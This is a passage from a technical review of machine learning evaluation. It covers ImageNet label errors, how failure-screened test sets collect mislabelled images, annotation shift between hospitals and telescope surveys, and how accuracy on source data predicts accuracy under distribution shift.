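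The last two columns show that the independence assumption fails badly. EVA-02 was right on 97% of the correctly labelled images but only 36% of the wrongly labelled ones. It also gave the recorded wrong label on at least about a third of the 4,150 wrongly labelled images. Its answers matched about 43,940 recorded labels, of which at most 42,570 can be valid, so at least 1,370 or so must be wrong labels. With independent errors, it would have matched almost none of the wrong labels.

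Supervised models probably gained so little from the new labels because they learned from training labels that people had collected in much the same way as the original test labels. Under the new labels, they lose credit for the errors they repeat and gain credit for other valid answers. For EVA-02, the two effects almost cancel. The multimodal models gained 5 to 6 points, and Volkov and colleagues conclude that models that depend less on supervised training are more sensitive to label quality.

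Some of that gain comes from accepting several answers per image, not from correcting wrong labels. Suggestions from an image-text model may also have nudged the annotators towards answers that similar models give. All seven annotators were Europeans without expert knowledge of wildlife, which matters because the dataset has many species of birds and snakes and many breeds of dog.

The 12% is also less certain than the project's size suggests. Guo compared ReImageNet with the 2020 relabelling from *Are we done with ImageNet?* and found that for 86% of images they agree on whether the original label is right. In both, 3,008 labels are marked wrong. Another 2,402 are marked wrong only in ReImageNet, and 4,448 only in the 2020 relabelling.

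### Estimating errors in test sets derived from ImageNet

Several robustness test sets use ImageNet's classes with new images. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, ImageNet-R contains renditions such as drawings and toys, ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches, and ObjectNet contains photographs of objects taken specially for the purpose. Relabelling them all would be expensive, so Volkov and colleagues used two models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, to estimate a minimum number of wrong labels:

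1. On the original ImageNet images, they selected those to which both models gave the same class, and used the new labels to measure how often this joint answer was wrong. They did this separately for the classes in each derived set.
2. On the derived set, they measured how often the joint answer contradicted the recorded label.
3. They subtracted the rate in step 1 from the rate in step 2 and multiplied the difference by the number of images in the derived set on which the models agreed.

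For ImageNetV2, the calculation is (11.15% − 4.74%) × 6,801 ≈ 436 wrong labels.

| Test set | Images | Both models agree | Joint answer wrong on ImageNet | Joint answer contradicts the label | Minimum wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 6,801 | 4.74% | 11.15% | 436 (4.4%) |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 3,541 | 2.57% | 14.80% | 433 (5.8%) |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 22,622 | 2.97% | 4.99% | 456 (1.5%) |
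| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 33,120 | 4.74% | 13.38% | 2,861 (5.6%) |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 11,916 | 5.30% | 8.96% | 436 (2.3%) |

These numbers are true minimums only if the two models make the same mistake no more often on the new images than on ImageNet. If shared mistakes are more common on the new images, the calculation counts the extra ones as label errors. Shared mistakes only 1.7 times as common as on ImageNet would explain the whole excess on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. The factor is 2.4 for ImageNetV2, 2.8 for ImageNet-Sketch and 5.8 for ImageNet-A.

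A moderate increase is quite plausible for drawings. ReImageNet marks 410 single-label images as renditions. SigLIP2-g was wrong on 14.2% of these, compared with 10.3% of single-label images in general, and GPT-5.4 was wrong on 24.4%, compared with 22.1%. These rates are for each model separately, so they don't show how often both chose the same wrong class, but they are evidence against assuming that the models behave the same way on renditions as on other images.

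Strong models can also be wrong about the same ordinary photographs. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) flagged ImageNet images on which two highly ranked classifiers both rejected the recorded label, in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know Calibration, Cascading, and Cleaning*. They note that the method works better the more independent the two models are. Human checkers confirmed label errors in 66.5% of the flagged images that an older error-finding method had missed, but did not confirm them in the remaining third or so.

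Guo tested more directly whether a pair of models behaves consistently across image sets. He asked two multimodal models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to judge whether labels were right, and counted a label as wrong when both rejected it. The pair found 72% of the wrong labels in one selection of difficult ImageNet images, 47% in random ImageNet images, and only 7% in ImageNet-A, or one of the 14 errors a human annotator had found. This task differs from naming an object, but the results show that two models' error rates on one image set can be very different from their error rates on another.

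The scoring also differs between datasets, because any valid label counts as right on ImageNet, while the derived sets usually record one label per image. So when both models name another object that is in the image, the method treats the recorded label as a possible error even if it is correct.

Human labels support the estimate that at least 4.4% of ImageNetV2's labels are wrong: relabelling by Anzaku's group implies that 11.9% are. For ImageNet-A, the estimated minimum is 5.8%, and a small human sample gives about 10%. No comparable human check exists for the full ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch or ObjectNet, so their figures are better read as rough estimates than as guaranteed minimums.

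### Why difficult test sets collect wrong labels

When classifiers do very well on a test set, researchers often build a harder one from images that existing classifiers get wrong, a procedure called a failure screen. A correct prediction counts as an error when the label is wrong, so a failure screen keeps mislabelled images along with difficult ones.

Guo measured the effect in a single-author preprint dated November 2026. He ran failure screens on ImageNet's validation images and used ReImageNet to count the wrong labels among the remaining images. His wrong-label rate for the full set is 11.1%, slightly below the 12% reported by Volkov and colleagues, because he excluded the 2% of images that the ReImageNet annotators were unsure about.

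A single ResNet-50 misclassified about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those it misclassified had wrong labels. All 66 supervised classifiers in the study misclassified the same 1,892 images. Of the 1,833 with a definite annotation, 61% had wrong labels and another 26% had a valid label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind of image that screening for shared errors is meant to find.

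The share of wrong labels after a screen depends on how many of them remain. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the full set, c the share of wrongly labelled images that remain, and f the share of all images that remain. The share of wrong labels among the remaining images is then:

θ = πc / f

The strictest screen kept about 21% of the wrongly labelled images (c) and 3.7% of all images (f). Wrongly labelled images made up 11.1% of the set before screening, so their share of the images that remained (θ) was 11.1% × 21% / 3.7%, or roughly 61% when calculated from unrounded figures. The screen kept only 1.6% of the correctly labelled images, so a wrongly labelled image was about 13 times as likely to remain as a correctly labelled one.

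Across many screens, the error rate rose by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of remaining images halved. When adding more classifiers made the screen stricter, the factor was 1.34. Going from one ResNet-50 to all 66 classifiers halves the number of images about 2.6 times, so the error rate should rise from 28% to 28% × 1.34^2.6 ≈ 60%. The measured rate was 61%.

The pattern was stronger on ImageNetV2. All 66 classifiers misclassified the same 726 of its 10,000 images, and 67% of these had wrong labels according to the relabelling by Anzaku's group. The curve fitted on ImageNet had predicted 46%. Using the two multimodal judges instead of the human labels gave an estimate of 53%, so the exact amount of enrichment is uncertain.

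The released ImageNet-A is an exception. One annotator judged 200 of its images without seeing any model's answers, could decide on 140, and found that 10% of those had wrong labels (95% interval 5 to 16%). Ordinary ImageNet images have a label error rate of 11.1%, or 6.5% counting only ImageNet-A's 200 classes.

Part of the explanation is that the classifier used for the screen could choose only among those 200 classes. Guo applied a similar screen to ImageNet's own images of the same classes. When the classifier could choose among all 1,000 classes, 6.9% of the images remained, and 28% of these had wrong labels. With 200 classes, only 2.3% remained, and 24% of these had wrong labels. The restriction prevents many confusions with the other 800 classes. These confusions seem to be about as common on correctly labelled images as on wrongly labelled ones, so preventing them removes many more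 images without raising the share with wrong labels.

This explains why the error rate is far below the 60% that the curve predicts for such a strict screen. It can't explain a rate as low as 10%, because even the restricted screen raised the error rate from 6.5% to 24%. For ImageNet-A, people also selected clear pictures of single objects after the screen, a step the test did not include. That selection probably removed most of the remaining label errors.

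Some enrichment may remain. The annotator could not decide on 60 of the 200 images, and the share of wrong labels ranges from 7% if all 60 are counted as right to 37% if all are counted as wrong. In a separate check on images with known errors, the annotator missed 4 of 14 wrong labels, and correcting for this raises the estimate to 14%.

ImageNet-Hard, another test set built from images that a model got wrong, still has many label errors. It consists of images that CLIP misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops, and about half of them come from ImageNet. According to ReImageNet's labels, 32% of those ImageNet images have no correct label among their accepted answers.

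Such a high error rate need not change a model's measured accuracy much. When Guo added the correct classes to the accepted answers but kept the old ones, the best classifier's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When he dropped the images without any ImageNet class and accepted only classes that the annotators had found, its score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because it gained credit for many correct answers but lost credit for others that had matched a wrong label. About 23% of the original labels in this second comparison were wrong. If the classifier's errors had been independent of the label errors, a true accuracy of 65.3% would have given a score of about 51% on the original labels. Its actual score was much higher because it repeated some of the wrong labels and was more accurate on the correctly labelled images.

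Many of the images that most classifiers get wrong are hard even with correct labels. In the ImageNet validation set, 5,735 images were each misclassified by at least 50 of the 66 classifiers, and 36 other models averaged 22% accuracy on them. On the 444 of these images for which both relabelling projects confirmed the recorded class as the only one present, the 36 models averaged 44%, far below their 79% on the full validation set. The corresponding figures for ImageNetV2 were 23%, 45% and 72%.

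These findings need independent confirmation. The preprint is new, its code and data have not yet been released, and several explanations, including the one for ImageNet-A, come from analyses that Guo added after seeing the main results. But the basic effect does not depend on one set of labels, because the strictest screen's error rate was even higher, at 69%, under the older relabelling project's labels.

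### When wrong labels change the ranking of models

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined whether label errors change which model scores better. They used confident learning, which compares a model's predicted probabilities with the recorded labels, to flag 5,440 suspicious ImageNet validation images. Five crowd workers checked each flagged image and confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the validation set. That figure is a lower limit because nobody checked the images that the method did not flag, so it is compatible with ReImageNet's 12%.

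Removing or correcting these errors did not change the ranking of the models on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. On the mislabelled images alone, however, larger models scored higher than smaller models on the original labels and lower on the corrected ones, because they repeated more of the systematic errors. Northcutt and colleagues then gradually raised the share of originally mislabelled images in the test set. On ImageNet, an increase of six percentage points was enough for ResNet-18 to overtake the larger ResNet-50 in accuracy on the corrected labels. On CIFAR-10, five points were enough for VGG-11 to overtake the larger VGG-19.

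The point at which two models change places is easy to calculate. Suppose that, by corrected labels, one model leads by g points on images whose original label was right and trails by h points on the others. They tie when the share of mislabelled images is:

N = g / (g + h)

Among ReImageNet's single-label images, DINOv3 leads SigLIP2 by 0.53 points where the original label was right and trails by 7.09 points where it was wrong. The two models would tie if about 7% of the labels were wrong, or 0.53 / (0.53 + 7.09). The actual share was 8.8%, which puts SigLIP2 ahead by a little over 0.1 points. On all images with a valid class, SigLIP2 trails DINOv3 by 0.7 points under the original labels and leads by 0.7 points under the new ones, although the wider choice of valid answers contributes to this change. EVA-02 ranks first under both sets of labels. GPT-5.4 does better than EVA-02 on mislabelled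 images but trails by 16 points on the others, so about 60% of the single-label images would have to be mislabelled before GPT-5.4 overtook it.

Rankings therefore change mainly when models have similar overall accuracy but behave differently on mislabelled images. In the newer results, this difference is related more to the type of training than to model size. All three multimodal models did better than the supervised ones on mislabelled images, so the 2021 advice to prefer smaller models when labels are noisy may not apply beyond the supervised networks that Northcutt and colleagues tested.

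On the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, strict correction changed the ranking of 103 models only slightly. Kendall's τ between the rankings before and after correction was 0.93, where 1 means the rankings are identical, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places.

Label corrections can have a larger effect on conclusions about robustness. Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy on new data lies above what its accuracy on the original data predicts. On the whole of ImageNet-Hard, the average effective robustness of 22 image-text models was −3.7 points with the original labels and +2.1 with the corrected ones, which would turn a disadvantage into an advantage. But many of those corrections came from the multimodal judges, which chose from classes that an image-text model had helped propose. On the ImageNet half, where people made the corrections, the average rose from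 −12.5 to −8.4 points.

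## What happens when two sources label the same kind of image differently?

Annotation shift occurs when two sources label the same kind of image differently, as when annotators at one hospital call a shadow "pneumonia" and those at another call it "infiltration". Having several people label each image does not fix this if they all come from the same hospital, because nine annotators from the second hospital would still choose "infiltration". It does largely cancel out random mistakes. If each annotator errs one time in ten, independently of the others, a majority vote of nine is almost always right.

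### One set of X-rays with two sets of labels

Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, compared two sets of labels for the same images. They took 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge University Hospitals, each with its written report. Two consultant radiologists labelled the images without seeing the reports or the patients' histories, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. The same two radiologists also labelled the reports without seeing the images.

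The two readers of the reports agreed almost perfectly on consolidation (air spaces in the lung filled with fluid or other material), with a kappa of 0.94, but the kappa between the report labels and the image labels was only about 0.22. Adding more report readers would hardly have changed the disagreement between reports and images. Of the 148 cases labeled positive for consolidation from the report, 93 were not labeled positive from the image. Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) showed the opposite pattern, as 123 of the 165 cases labeled positive from the image were not labeled positive from the report.

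Some of this disagreement is noise, because the radiologists agreed much less on images than on reports, with a kappa of only 0.15 for atelectasis. But the senior radiologist also found a systematic cause. "Lung opacity" describes any area of increased density, while "consolidation" is a more specific interpretation that often depends on the patient's history. Whoever wrote the report usually knew that history, so the report's label and the image's label can differ without either being wrong.

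The classifiers' average AUC for consolidation also changed with the labels, from 0.77 with the image labels to 0.71 with the report labels. That difference is about as large as the average loss on X-rays between scanner manufacturers described earlier, even though the images were the same both times. For effusion (fluid around the lungs), the models ranked almost identically under the two sets of labels, with a rank correlation of 0.96. For atelectasis, the correlation was only about 0.21 among fine-tuned image-text models, so which of them looked best depended largely on the labels.

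### Training on one collection and testing on another

When a classifier is used at another hospital, the images usually change along with the labels. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) studied this with over 200,000 chest X-rays from four public collections: ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from Boston, and PadChest from Alicante in Spain. Software extracted most of the labels from radiology reports, but physicians had labelled 27% of PadChest by hand.

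The team matched 18 findings across the collections and trained convolutional networks on each collection. They then tested every network on every collection that had the relevant label. The results depended heavily on the finding:

- An enlarged heart, oedema (fluid in the lungs) and effusion transferred best.
- Atelectasis, consolidation, emphysema, hernia and lung opacity transferred reasonably well.
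- Infiltration transferred worst, especially between the NIH and PadChest.
- Networks from other collections did poorly on the NIH's pneumonia labels but well on pneumonia elsewhere.

Cohen and colleagues argued that the labels had shifted more than the images, because a change in the images alone would not leave over half of the findings largely unaffected while the rest varied so much. They proposed treating each output as specific to its training data, for example as "NIH pneumonia" instead of pneumonia in general.

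They also compared labels that different groups had given to the same NIH images. For pneumonia, the F1 score between the original labels and a later relabelling for a Kaggle competition was only 10%. This comparison exaggerates the disagreement, because the Kaggle radiologists had marked lung opacity, which Cohen and colleagues counted as pneumonia too. For two sets of positive labels, F1 is:

F1 = 2 × (images positive in both) / (positives in the first set + positives in the second set)

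If one set of labels has 19 times as many positives as the other, F1 between them cannot exceed 2 / (1 + 19), or 10%, even if the larger set includes every positive from the smaller one. For opacity, where the Kaggle labellers and the Google researchers who relabelled the images were answering nearly the same question, F1 between the two sets was 73%.

The extraction software could also have caused part of the shift. Cohen and colleagues thought this unlikely, because two programs applied to MIMIC-CXR had disagreed on at most 0.6% of clear positive and negative labels. But the programs still differed widely on rare findings. In the MIMIC-CXR images used in the study, one marked 972 fractures and the other 696.

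### Why a change in the images could spare some diagnoses

A change in the images need not affect all findings to a similar degree, although the main argument depends on it doing so. In COOS-7, the wells determined the labels, so no annotation shift was possible, yet one of the seven classes accounted for nearly all the accuracy lost on the other microscope.

X-ray findings also differ in size. An enlarged heart covers a large part of the image, while a fracture may be a thin line. Cohen and colleagues reduced each image to 224 by 224 pixels. If the original image shows an area 40 centimetres wide, each pixel in the reduced image covers almost 2 millimetres. A little extra blur can then erase a fracture or a small nodule without changing the outline of the heart.

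Some early results for a network trained on NIH data, which Cohen and colleagues showed in a talk about the study, suggest that both explanations are partly right:

| Finding | AUC on NIH images | AUC on PadChest images |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Nodule | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Consolidation | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Pneumonia | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Infiltration | 0.73 | 0.60 |

A nodule is a small spot and a mass is a larger one, so an image change that mainly hides small details would explain why the AUC fell for nodules but not for masses. It would not explain why the classifier scored higher on pneumonia and consolidation in Spain. Poor NIH labels would explain those higher scores, because they lower the score on the NIH's own test images. Alternatively, the Spanish patients without these conditions may have had healthier lungs, which would make the positive cases easier to recognise.

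Oedema was among the findings that transferred best, even though the NIH images in the study included only 82 cases of it among 30,805, so a shortage of examples does not generally explain poor transfer. Good transfer also does not prove that the labels match. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) warn that networks may use tubes and ventilators as signs of severe illness. This cue will work at any hospital where the sickest patients need the same equipment.

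Two further experiments by Cohen and colleagues also fail to separate differences in labelling from differences in the images. In the first, a network trained only on the target hospital's data did better than one trained on all the other collections, but a network trained on local data learns the hospital's image characteristics as well as its labelling practices. In the second, they trained one network with a separate output for each finding in each collection, and encouraged the outputs for the same finding to use similar weights. The weights for masses, nodules, fibrosis and some other findings still differed between collections. Different labelling rules could cause this, but so could scanners that show the same nodule with different contrast.

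The study makes annotation shift very plausible for infiltration and pneumonia, but it does not show that labels shifted more than images overall.

### Newer tests against radiologists' labels

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH data and tested them on 720 X-rays from Stanford and 3,000 from Hanoi. In both external sets, the labels were the consensus of three or five radiologists. The table compares average AUC over the findings that each external set shares with the NIH data:

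| External test | Network | AUC at the NIH | AUC at the new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 8 findings | DenseNet-121 | 0.857 | 0.824 |
| Stanford, 8 findings | Vision transformer | 0.844 | 0.803 |
| Hanoi, 10 findings | DenseNet-121 | 0.829 | 0.893 |
| Hanoi, 10 findings | Vision transformer | 0.817 | 0.886 |

Both networks did better on X-rays from Hanoi than on those from the NIH hospital that supplied their training data. Chapagai and colleagues consider this consistent with cleaner labels in Hanoi, since software produced the NIH labels from radiology reports. The Hanoi images may also have been easier to classify. They were all taken from back to front, whereas 38% of the NIH test images were taken from front to back, a view that hospitals often use for patients too ill to stand.

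The NIH test set has 3,893 images labelled infiltration and 276 labelled pneumonia, so infiltration is about 14 times as common. The Hanoi data has 58 labelled infiltration and 246 labelled pneumonia, so pneumonia is about four times as common. The patients surely differed, but such a large reversal suggests that the two sources also used the words differently.

Annotation shift can also make a decision threshold unsuitable. If a new hospital counts milder cases as positive, the best threshold changes, even when the network still ranks the images well. With a threshold set on NIH data, DenseNet-121 found 42.4% of oedema cases at the NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, where its AUC for oedema was still 0.83. A change of scanner or patients could have had the same effect, so the drop alone does not show that annotation shift caused it.

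Rafferty and Rajan removed some obvious differences between the four collections that Cohen and colleagues had used. They kept only X-rays taken from back to front and six well-defined findings, and excluded infiltration as too vague. Many networks still failed badly. A DenseNet-161 trained on MIMIC-CXR had an AUC of 0.879 on that collection but 0.501 on CheXpert, which is no better than guessing, even though the same program had extracted the labels for both.

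Different labelling habits are unlikely to explain so large a loss. In the Cambridge study, classifiers still averaged 0.71 for consolidation when scored against report labels, even though those labels agreed poorly with the image labels. Results also varied widely between similar networks trained on the same data. After training on CheXpert, ResNet-101 scored 0.880 on PadChest, while ResNeXt-101 scored only 0.543. Each network was trained only once, so chance in training may have contributed to the losses along with differences in the images. Another network distinguished the four collections almost perfectly, which confirms that the images differ but doesn't show that those differences caused the losses.

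### When a telescope changes both the image and the label

Labels for galaxies depend on the instrument more directly, because people assign them by looking at telescope images. In the Galaxy Zoo project, volunteers answer a series of questions about each galaxy, such as whether it has a bar (a straight band of stars across its centre). Their answers are recorded as vote fractions, so if 25 of 40 volunteers see a bar, the fraction is 0.625. If a blurrier image hides the ends of the bar, only 18 might see it, which lowers the fraction to 0.45. With a 50% threshold, the label then changes from "bar" to "no bar". Asking 4,000 volunteers instead of 40 would only give a more precise estimate of the lower fraction.

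In *From Galaxy Zoo DECaLS to BASS/MzLS*, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained a network on volunteers' votes on about 250,000 galaxies from the DECaLS sky survey, then applied it to images from two other surveys, BASS and MzLS. The BASS camera has coarser pixels than the other two, and resampling its images to the same scale leaves them with different background noise.

For the test, they used 3,618 galaxies in a strip of sky that both sets of surveys had photographed, of which 835 had enough votes. They also adapted the network to the new images without using any new labels:

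1. The network's final layer, which turns image features into answers, stays fixed.
2. The program groups the new galaxies' features around the fixed weights for each answer.
3. Galaxies close enough to one of these groups receive its answer as a provisional label.
4. The rest of the network trains on these provisional labels, so that the new images produce features that the old final layer can use.

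The table shows accuracy before and after this adaptation for six of the ten questions:

| Question | DECaLS images | BASS/MzLS, before | BASS/MzLS, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth or featured? | 94.8% | 83.4% | 87.5% |
| Disc seen edge-on? | 98.8% | 86.7% | 92.6% |
| Bar? | 82.1% | 75.9% | 83.4% |
| How tightly wound are the spiral arms? | 79.1% | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| How many spiral arms? | 74.9% | 83.5% | 86.0% |
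| How rounded? | 93.6% | 90.5% | 87.7% |

The first two columns cover different galaxies, so the difference between them doesn't reflect only the change of instrument. This may be why accuracy on the number of arms appears to rise, although Ye and colleagues describe the change as a fall of roughly 9%. Both sets of surveys photographed the 3,618 galaxies, so a fairer baseline would be the network's accuracy on the DECaLS images of those same galaxies.

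The labels in this test came from volunteers who looked at DECaLS images, but the network classified BASS and MzLS images. If a bar was visible only in the sharper DECaLS image, a classification of "no bar" counted as an error, even if volunteers would also have found no bar in the blurrier image.

A later Galaxy Zoo campaign also collected votes on images from BASS and MzLS. Against those votes, the adapted network was 65.6% accurate on how tightly the arms are wound and 74.7% accurate on how many there are, compared with 79.5% and 86.0% in the table. Ye and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that resolution affects how volunteers judge fine detail. The evidence is weak because each figure comes from fewer than 100 galaxies and the two comparisons use different galaxies. They also report no obvious bias in the new votes, but they base this mainly on the votes' agreement with predictions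 from another network trained on Galaxy Zoo votes.

This kind of adaptation cannot correct annotation shift. Because the final layer stays fixed, the network still tends to label images the way volunteers labelled DECaLS images. That helps an astronomer who wants one consistent catalogue, but it lowers the network's score when its answers are compared with the new survey's own votes.

### When the questions change

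The questions in Galaxy Zoo have also changed between campaigns. *A General-Purpose VLM Can Teach an Astronomy Foundation Model to Better Recognize Galaxy Morphology* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes how the second campaign replaced a few broad classes with a branching series of questions. A campaign for distant galaxies added questions about clumps and signs of mergers, and the DECaLS campaign revised the answer choices for bulges, spiral arms and interactions.

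Changing the answers that volunteers can choose from can change an image's label, even if each volunteer sees the same thing as before. Suppose 60% of volunteers see a bar. If the choices are "bar" and "no bar", "bar" wins. If the choices are "strong bar", "weak bar" and "no bar", the votes may split 30%, 30% and 40%, and "no bar" wins. Adding the "strong bar" and "weak bar" votes recovers the original label here, but this is possible only if the votes are still available.

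The order of the questions also matters. The DECaLS campaign asks volunteers about a bar only if they have called the galaxy "featured" and not edge-on. If a blurry image leads more volunteers to answer "smooth", fewer vote on bars, and some galaxies drop out of the test for that question.

A classifier with a fixed list of outputs usually needs a new final layer and new labels when the set of possible answers changes. A model that reads the question as text can attempt a new question without retraining. Zhang and colleagues tested three such models on galaxies chosen to include many rare answers. The best, Qwen3.5-9B, answered 52% of questions correctly for one survey and 57% for another, compared with about 34% for guessing. They judged the models too unreliable to replace human labellers, but the models' answers were useful as extra training data for a specialised galaxy network.

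### Looking for annotation shift without new labels

The direction of a classifier's errors can sometimes suggest that two sources label differently. In *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning*, a student thesis at TU Delft, Ralitsa Ianatchkova (2026) trains a model on each source and tests it on the other. If hospital B grades arthritis more severely than hospital A, a model trained on A's data should grade B's images lower than B does, and a model trained on B's data should grade A's images higher than A does. In her experiments with synthetic data and hip X-rays, annotation shift (a difference in how sources label) produced this kind of asymmetry, and the pattern differed from those caused by other shifts.

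A scanner that makes joints look more damaged could produce similar errors, so Ianatchkova first trains a classifier to tell the two sources' images apart. If the classifier fails, a difference in the images becomes a less likely explanation. For the public chest X-ray collections, such a classifier is almost perfect, so this check cannot rule out a difference in the images.

She also defines annotation shift differently, as a change in the probability of a label given the patient's true condition instead of given the image. When blur hides a galaxy's bar, volunteers may still label any given image as they would have before, so there is no annotation shift under the image-based definition. But a galaxy that truly has a bar is now more likely to be labelled "no bar", which is annotation shift under her definition.

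### Separating images from labels with a crossed design

Researchers can measure the effect of labeling differences directly by collecting new labels. They draw a random sample of images from each source, mix the samples, and have annotators from both sources label every image. Each group follows its usual rules and has its usual information, such as the patient's history. Both groups should use the same number of annotators per image, because otherwise a difference in random error could look like a difference in rules. The researchers then score one fixed classifier against both sets of labels.

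Here is an invented example with 1,000 images from each source and a classifier trained on source A:

| | Labels from group A | Labels from group B |
|---|---|---|
| Images from source A | 90% | 82% |
| Images from source B | 84% | 72% |

An ordinary external test compares only the first cell with the last, a gap of 18 points. That gap can be split in two ways using the other two cells. If the images are changed first, the score drops 6 points (90 to 84), then another 12 when the labels are changed (84 to 72). If the labels are changed first, it drops 8 points (90 to 82), then another 10 when the images are changed (82 to 72).

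The two ways give different answers because the groups' disagreement costs the classifier more on images from B. This could happen if those images are blurrier and the groups treat doubtful cases differently. Averaging the two orders gives a single split. With a(i, j) as the accuracy on images from source i with labels from group j:

image part = ½ [a(A, A) − a(B, A)] + ½ [a(A, B) − a(B, B)] = ½ (6 + 10) = 8 points

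labelling part = ½ [a(A, A) − a(A, B)] + ½ [a(B, A) − a(B, B)] = ½ (8 + 12) = 10 points

The two parts always add up to the full gap. All four cells are still worth reporting, because the average hides the extra drop on images from B. Having group A label only the sample from B takes less work, and it gives the 84% and therefore one of the two splits.

The "image part" includes every difference between the samples, such as sicker patients or different class frequencies. Isolating the instrument's effect would require both devices to record the same objects, as the telescopes did in the overlapping strip of sky. The labelling part is easier to estimate because both groups judge the same images. If switching from group A's labels to group B's turns 120 correct answers on the A images into errors and 40 errors into correct answers, accuracy falls by 8 points, with a standard error of about 1.2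 points.

Fytas and colleagues came close to producing such a table, though they compared two ways of labelling instead of two groups of annotators. Besides the Cambridge X-rays, they had radiologists label 735 from MIMIC-CXR, again once from only the images and once from only the reports. Scoring one fixed network on both sets of X-rays, against both kinds of label, would fill all four cells. The split would be only approximate, because no senior radiologist settled disagreements over the MIMIC-CXR images, and the annotators labelled two sections of each report separately. Even a complete table would not show which group is right, and if both groups miss the same faint tumour, only a biopsy or a better scan would reveal the error.

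## Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on new data?

A laboratory choosing a classifier for a new instrument often knows only how accurate each candidate is on the source data. It wants to know whether the most accurate candidate on that data will also be the most accurate on the target data.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and found that, for many pairs of source and target datasets, the models ranked in almost the same order on both. Across models, accuracy on the target data (OOD accuracy) was close to a linear function of accuracy on new source images (ID accuracy) after they applied the same transformation to both. This pattern is called accuracy on the line.

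### The line and its transformation

The line has the form

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = β · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + α

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Its inverse Φ⁻¹, the probit transform, turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 90% into 1.28 and 95% into 1.64. The slope β and the intercept α depend on the pair of datasets.

A straight line fitted to untransformed accuracies eventually leaves the range from 0 to 100%. Recht and colleagues' line for CIFAR-10, which has a slope of 1.69, predicts a negative accuracy on the new images for a classifier with 40% accuracy on the original ones.

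With β = 1 and α = −0.5, two classifiers with ID accuracies of 90% and 95% have these predicted OOD accuracies:

Φ(1.28 − 0.5) = Φ(0.78) ≈ 78%

Φ(1.64 − 0.5) = Φ(1.14) ≈ 87%

Five points gained on the source data bring nine on the target data. The same line gives very different losses at different levels of accuracy:

| ID accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 19 |
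| 70% | 51% | 19 |
| 90% | 78% | 12 |
| 95% | 87% | 8 |
| 99% | 97% | 2 |

All five of these classifiers lie on one line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on new data, so a smaller drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a classifier handles the shift better.

### Where the fit is tight and where it is loose

Miller and colleagues trained many kinds of model on source data, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours, random forests, convolutional networks and vision transformers. On CIFAR-10 they also varied model size and training settings, tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained on random subsets of 1 to 80% of the images. These changes affected accuracy on both source and new data, but the models stayed on the same line relating the two.

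The table gives R², the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line accounts for:

| Source data | Target data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeated collection | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, pictures taken from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same test images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
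| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras at other locations | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras, models without pretraining | Cameras at other locations | 0.536 | 63 |

Accuracy on familiar data tracks accuracy on new data most closely where researchers repeated the original data collection or drew on a similar collection. On the wildlife camera images, the relationship is much looser for models without pretraining. Those cameras differ in angle, lighting and background, which is closer to what a new instrument changes.

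In-distribution (ID) accuracy does not predict out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy on Camelyon17-WILDS, a dataset for detecting tumour in tissue tiles from several hospitals. The OOD tiles come from a hospital that contributed no training data, and they differ mainly in staining and imaging. Models with an ID accuracy of about 95% had OOD accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95%.

The spread remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs, so random variation between runs doesn't explain it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not reduce the spread. Strong data augmentation (random changes to the training images) reduced it but did not remove it.

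Another possible cause is that tiles from one slide or hospital resemble each other. A large test set then holds much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated images would, as with the four plates from the collaborating institution in COOS-7. To test this, Miller and colleagues built CIFAR-10 sets from altered copies of a few original images. OOD accuracy varied far more when the copies were in the test set than when they were in the training set. This makes the explanation plausible for Camelyon17, though the team did not confirm it on the tissue tiles.

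### A model that produces the line

Miller and colleagues also showed how such a line can arise in a simple case. Suppose there are two classes, and the images of each form a round Gaussian cloud with spread s, one centred at m and the other at −m. A linear classifier that judges images along a direction w of length 1 has an accuracy of Φ(w · m / s), so

Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) = w · m / s

In the target data, the distance between the centres changes by a factor a, the spread changes by a factor c, and the centres also move by an amount b in a random direction u. Then

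Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (a / c) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b (w · u) / (c s)

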